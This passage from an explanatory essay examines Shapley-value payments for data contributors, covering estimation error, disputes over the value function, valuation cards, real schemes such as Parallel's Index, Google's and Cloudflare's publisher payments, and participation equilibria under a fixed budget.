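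Errors matter more as the number of parties grows. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, follow one party with a fixed dataset while other parties keep joining. When there are many parties, they show that

φᵢ ≈ (mᵢ/m̄) × cᵢ × [1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)]/n.

Here mᵢ is the number of records that party i holds, m̄ is the average number per party, and cᵢ measures how far the party's records differ from everyone else's in ways that change the score. If mᵢ = m̄ and cᵢ = 1, the value is about 0.052 with n = 100 parties and 0.00098 with n = 10,000. An error of 0.001 is about 2% of the first value and larger than the second. An estimate is therefore useful only if its error shrinks faster than log n/n.

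The formula also gives a party whose records match the general mix a cᵢ of zero, so its value shrinks faster than any other party's. The proof assumes that the other parties are independent draws from one population and that v depends smoothly on the mix of records, not their number. But real models usually improve with more of the same data. The experiments used a simulated population of up to 3,500 parties that met the assumptions, so they don't show how well the formula works for hospitals.

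Another response to estimation error is to pay less when the estimate is uncertain. *FedMark-FM* (2026), a design for markets in which parties jointly adapt a large model, subtracts a safety margin from each estimated value, based on the size of past errors. This protects the buyer from overpaying, but it takes a larger share of pay from small contributors. With a margin of 0.5, A and B would each get 2.5 instead of 3, losing a sixth of their pay, while C would get 5.5 instead of 6, losing a twelfth. The buyer would keep the other 1.5.

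### Agreeing on v, testing it and publishing it

Fixing v before anyone calculates a payment prevents a valuator from trying several versions and keeping the most convenient one. Diehl and Wilson suggest agreement among the parties, records of how the valuator built v, or standards that a regulator sets for a particular field. But parties often know roughly what data they have. If C knows that its records are unique, it will argue for a strict score, while A and B will want a generous one. If they must agree on v in advance, the parties will bargain over money by arguing about a technical choice, and the hospital with the best statisticians is most likely to win.

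If there is a buyer, the contract can reduce disputes over v by stating a price for each level of performance in advance. Without a buyer, the hospitals could average several versions of v that they agree are acceptable, so they don't have to settle on one. Because the Shapley value is linear, each hospital would then receive the average of its payments under those versions.

Robustness checks show how much the remaining choices matter. Tamine and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes a measure of how far one can shift the weight between two scores before a given number of pairs of parties swap places in the ranking. Both sets of values come from the same trained models, so the check takes very little extra computation. It works for accuracy, F1 and similar scores, but not for every score, and it concerns the order of the parties rather than the amounts they receive. For payments, Diehl and Wilson's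 methods for gaming v are more useful. An honest valuator can run them for each party in turn and report the lowest and highest payment that the acceptable versions of v allow. A range of 2.9 to 3.1 for A would leave little to dispute, but if the range is 2 to 4, the hospitals should know this before they sign.

Naggita and LaChance want such details on a published *valuation card*, or DValCard. The card describes the data and how the valuator prepared them, the valuation method, the learning algorithm, the score, the test set and the results. It also includes a diagram of when valuation took place and a section on ethical issues. Their sample card covers 1,600 records of handwritten digits. It reports that the lowest-valued fifth contained too many 3s, 4s, 5s and 6s, and it advises against using the values to select data because accuracy fell.

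A and B could see from a card that someone had scored half-informed models at almost nothing, but not whether that was right. A biased valuator could fill it in truthfully after choosing among respectable options. Diehl and Wilson doubt that transparency is enough while the valuator remains free to choose v. Naggita and LaChance acknowledge that it may be hard to enforce the cards or persuade people to use them. A card works best when the parties can demand a recalculation under a different version of v.

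### Does every payment rule need a measure of worth?

One defence of valuation is that the alternatives also depend on a judgement about what data are worth. Naggita and LaChance suggest that fixed prices, set in advance without using a model, may often be fairer and more consistent. But a fixed price per record is the same however useful the record is, so a hospital with 1,000 routine cases earns ten times as much as one with 100 cases of a rare disease. Diehl and Wilson themselves write that even market prices reflect subjective assessments. The need to choose v is therefore a weak reason to replace the Shapley value with a simpler rule that depends on a similar, less visible choice.

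The defence leaves out how many assumptions each rule requires. A price per record requires one number, and an equal split of a buyer's payment requires none. For three hospitals, leave-one-out requires the values of four coalitions and the Shapley value requires seven. Only one of those seven is the value of the model that the group will use, and the whole range from 2 to 4 in A's payment came from different ways of scoring the other six models.

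When the contributors are a few hospitals, each may already use a model trained on its own records, and its doctors can say how useful it is. With two hospitals, computing the Shapley value requires only the worth of each hospital's own model and of the joint model. A patient who contributes one record to a pool of thousands has no such model, and that patient's payment depends almost entirely on the scores of models that nobody would ever use.

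## Payment schemes in use

Parallel Web Systems, a company that sells web search to developers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), launched a payment scheme called Index in May 2026. In its launch post, Parallel (2026) promised to pay the owners of web content according to an estimate of each source's Shapley value. The first partners include The Atlantic, the data company PitchBook, several independent newsletter writers and Fortune (2026), which reported on the launch. Web search suits this kind of scheme because an AI system may base its answer on only ten pages. Removing one page can change the answer, and this can be tested without retraining a model, whereas a single patient's record has little effect in a pool of thousands.

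### How Parallel estimates a source's value

Parag Agrawal, Parallel's chief executive, explained the idea in Sequoia Capital's *Parallel’s Parag Agrawal*, an interview on the podcast of one of the company's investors:

1. Remove one source from the material the agent can search, and run the task again.
2. Check whether the result is worse.
3. If it is, find out how much extra computing would restore the lost quality. If a cent's worth is enough, the source was worth about a cent.

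This is a leave-one-out test that includes the price of replacing the source. The Shapley value requires the same comparison for every combination of sources, and ten sources form 1,023 combinations. Agrawal said it might cost several dollars to work out that a publisher is owed one dollar. Parallel therefore runs a limited number of simulations in which the agent works without a page, a site or a group of sites, and trains models on the results to predict Shapley values. Agrawal is confident in these estimates, but neither the interview nor the launch post gives error rates or explains how Parallel scores the quality of an agent's work.

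These details matter most when several sources report the same fact. Suppose two newspapers supply the same fact to an answer and a newsletter supplies another, and each fact is worth 6 cents. Like hospitals A and B, each newspaper duplicates the other, so a test that removes one source at a time would pay them nothing, while the Shapley value would pay them 3 cents each. A model could learn the Shapley division from simulations that remove both newspapers together, but not from single removals alone.

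Parallel says that overlap lowers a source's pay. Its launch post promises higher pay for content that is hard to replace, and its *See what your content is worth to AI agents* says that an expert writer can earn more per citation than a large publication with "commodity coverage". Neither page says whether the newspaper that broke a story earns more than one that repeated it. Replacement pricing could cut the pay of both. If a cent of extra searching would find the same fact on a third site, this pricing values the fact at no more than a cent, however much reporting it took.

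False identities may also become a problem. Owners register by web domain, and Parallel plans to let any publisher sign up without negotiating. Someone who publishes rewritten versions of another site's articles on three domains would then look like three sources unless Parallel detects the connection.

#### Who pays

Developers pay Parallel for searches, and Parallel pays the publishers. Fortune reports that publications get a share of advertising revenue when agents use their content. Agrawal projected in the interview that if two to ten percent of spending on AI for knowledge work went to web data, the total would far exceed what such data earn now outside closed platforms like Facebook. The company hasn't published the share it pays out, so a publisher can't tell whether it is getting the full value of its contribution or a small fraction.

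The payment also depends on whose work the content supports. In Agrawal's example, a banker's use of an article brings its publisher more than his retired father's use of the same article. A source earns more by serving richer users, as with hospitals that can pay more for accuracy.

Parallel runs the search that decides which pages an agent sees. It also chooses the value function and makes the payments. Site owners can see which queries their content answers, how often agents use it and how unique it is. This is more information than most schemes provide, but it isn't enough to recalculate a payment under a different value function.

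### Paying for each use

Other companies meter use without estimating Shapley values. Cloudflare, which runs network services for more than a fifth of the web, first let publishers charge AI companies for each page the companies fetched. It is moving to payment for use because, as Conroy explains in *Making AI search smarter*, an AI company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. In one of Cloudflare's experiments, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results.

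If every appearance earns the same fee, the two newspapers and the newsletter get equal amounts. This resembles the stand-alone rule, which also ignores overlap. But a search engine that drops the second newspaper from its results to save a fee pays it nothing, so overlap can still affect payments.

Google pays publishers only when it judges that their content has "significantly" contributed to an AI answer, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). Participants see a monthly sum but not how Google calculated it. *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* (The Information) puts the number of participants at roughly 100. *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026), citing The Information, puts the payments at about 0.1% of the publishers' advertising revenue. Payments reportedly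 vary widely (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*). Without knowing the method, nobody outside Google can tell whether the variation reflects differences in contribution.

Even a well-measured use fee misses part of what a collection is worth. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) cites AirOps research on more than 548,000 pages, which found that about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves reaches its final answers. Pachal argues that the other 85% still has value, because uncited pages can shape an answer and may be needed for the next question. An application answering one question has little reason to pay for these pages, but a company building a search index benefits from having them.

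### Flat sums and shares by volume

Most known licensing deals don't measure contribution. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala et al., 2026) lists 73 publicly reported data deals. Only 16 had public prices, totaling about $677 million. Lump sums were common, such as News Corp's deal for about $250 million over five years. Only six deals included a revenue share for the people who created the data, and the only such payment with a public figure was $2,500.

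A lump sum depends on bargaining power as much as on the data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* that direct deals worth up to $50 million a year go mostly to the largest publishing groups, while metered rates start at a tenth of a cent per page. The two prices also cover different things. According to Agrawal, a fixed fee usually buys some training data, some protection from lawsuits and access to new articles.

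*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) puts Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books at $1.5 billion, which works out to about $3,000 per book, regardless of whether it is a best-selling textbook or a forgotten novel. As a payment for contribution, this would violate the null player axiom, because a book that contributed nothing to the model still receives $3,000. But the settlement compensates for unlawful copying, and a flat sum suits that purpose better because the wrong doesn't depend on how much the model learned.

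Pro-rata funds divide a sum among contributors according to how much data each supplies. The photo library Shutterstock, for instance, pays its contributors a share of what AI companies pay for a dataset, in proportion to how much of their material the dataset contains. If the three hospitals had equal numbers of records, such a fund would pay them 4 each. Any of them could raise its share by submitting each record twice under its own name, so the fund has to check for duplicates.

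### Training together without payments

Some groups share the benefit by giving every member a better model. In MELLODDY, a research project that ran from 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies jointly trained models that predict how molecules behave, while keeping their molecules and test results secret from one another. Each company had its own prediction layers on top of a part that all ten trained together. Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues (2023), in *MELLODDY*, found that all ten ended up with better models overall than they could train on their own data alone. The paper describes no payments between the companies based on what each one's data contributed.

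MELLODDY shows that large competitors will sometimes pool data without paying one another, but its members all had large data collections, and public money covered part of the cost. It offers little evidence about groups in which one member has fifty times as many records as another.

Each company could measure its own improvement, but a transfer rule also requires knowing whose data caused it. Calculating leave-one-out values would have required eleven joint training runs, and exact Shapley values 1,023.

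### Royalties for generated content

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing revenue among copyright owners by Shapley value. The players are the owners whose works trained the model. For a generated item, such as a picture, a coalition's value increases with the probability of that item under a model trained on its members' works. Each owner's share of the revenue is its Shapley value divided by the sum of all the owners' values.

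The formula determines how the owners divide their portion of the revenue, but not how large that portion is. Each work's share is also based on how likely it makes an output, though a likely picture won't necessarily sell. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because each coalition needs its own trained model or a good approximation of one.

Summaries of search results are an easier case, because testing a coalition of documents requires only another summary from the same model. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) proposes an algorithm for valuing the documents behind a summary. Testing every coalition of eight documents takes 255 summaries, which is practical in an experiment but not for every search.

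### What the law counts as reasonable

Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given users of connected products the right to have their data shared with other companies. A car owner, for example, can ask the manufacturer to send the car's data to an independent repair shop. Under Article 9, the manufacturer may charge the shop a reasonable and non-discriminatory price. The price can reflect the cost of making the data available and the investment in collecting them, and can include a margin. Small companies and non-profit research organisations pay at most the cost of making the data available.

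This standard is based on cost, which is not part of the Shapley value calculation. The Act applies only where the law obliges a company to hand over data, so hospitals that pool records voluntarily can still agree on Shapley payments. The standard would suit them poorly anyway, because it is a ceiling meant to stop data holders from overcharging and provides no method for dividing a joint gain.

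### Who joins when the budget is fixed

Flat fees, use fees and Shapley payments also differ in whom they persuade to take part. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform with a fixed budget B. Each party knows its own cost cᵢ of taking part, which the platform doesn't know, and decides whether to join. If the group S joins, the Shapley rule pays party i

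B × φᵢ(S)/v(S),

where φᵢ(S) is its Shapley value when only the members of S count. The value function has diminishing returns, and extra parties never lower it.

This payment rule can provably leave the group without a *pure Nash equilibrium*, a set of participants in which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. This can happen even if every party's cost is a small fraction of the budget. Under diminishing returns, each newcomer reduces the others' shares or leaves them unchanged. Some members may then no longer cover their costs and leave, which can make joining worthwhile for others, and the process may never end.

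A rule based on leave-one-out values avoids this. It pays party i

B × [v(S) − v(S without i)]/v(S).

An outsider gains by joining S when this payment would exceed its cost, which rearranges to v(S ∪ {i}) × (1 − cᵢ/B) > v(S). Now define

Φ(S) = v(S) × Π(1 − cⱼ/B),

where the product runs over the members j of S. Whenever a party gains by joining or leaving, Φ rises. There are only finitely many possible groups, so the moves must stop.

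In any group where they stop, v is at least roughly half of what the platform could have achieved if it had known every cost and chosen the best group it could afford. If no party's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, the guarantee is about 47% of that value. No other fixed formula that ignores costs can guarantee more than half.

The Shapley rule can perform worse than it does with the three hospitals. With a budget of 12 and the earlier preparation costs of 1 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, B receives 3 if all three join, which is less than its cost, so it leaves. A and C then get 6 each, and B has no reason to return. Under the leave-one-out rule, A and C also form a stable group, but so do B and C, because A would be paid nothing for joining them. The group could therefore keep B as the supplier of the information it shares with A, even though A's costs are lower.

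The fixed budget is the reason an equilibrium can fail to exist. If the buyer instead pays each party φᵢ(S), so that the total rises and falls with the value of the model, a stable group always exists. Whether the result applies to Index therefore depends on whether Parallel sets aside a fixed sum or a share of its revenue. Even with a fixed budget, Anagnostides and colleagues show that when parties keep adjusting their choices to what has worked in the past, the average value under the Shapley rule is still at least about half the best possible. The practical problem is more likely to be unstable membership than a collapse, and instability matters to hospitals that need time to prepare their records.

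### Do any groups pay each other by these rules?

Nobody has publicly reported a group of hospitals, companies or other parties that pay each other by the transfer rules of Ohrimenko and colleagues or Nguyen and colleagues. Index is the closest case, but outside customers fund it and the publishers don't receive a model in return. The tests of the transfer rules used photographs, digits and film reviews that researchers divided among imaginary parties.

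There is some demand for better arrangements. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) draws on discussions among nineteen practitioners from governments, companies and research institutes, and one of its seven conclusions is that data sharing needs stronger incentives and ways to share the benefits. This doesn't show that the practitioners would choose Shapley payments, or that a hospital would agree to pay a neighbouring hospital with more distinctive records.

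A real group could supply this evidence if it calculated its payments under several rules before signing and published which one it chose. This would show whether parties like A and B accept a bill of 3 each, whether all three can agree on a value function once they know what they would pay under it, and whether anyone leaves after the first payment. Evidence from several groups would be better, since a group whose members already trust each other might accept almost any rule. A scheme that everyone signs could still be unfair to A, if A signed because no other hospital would share data with it.
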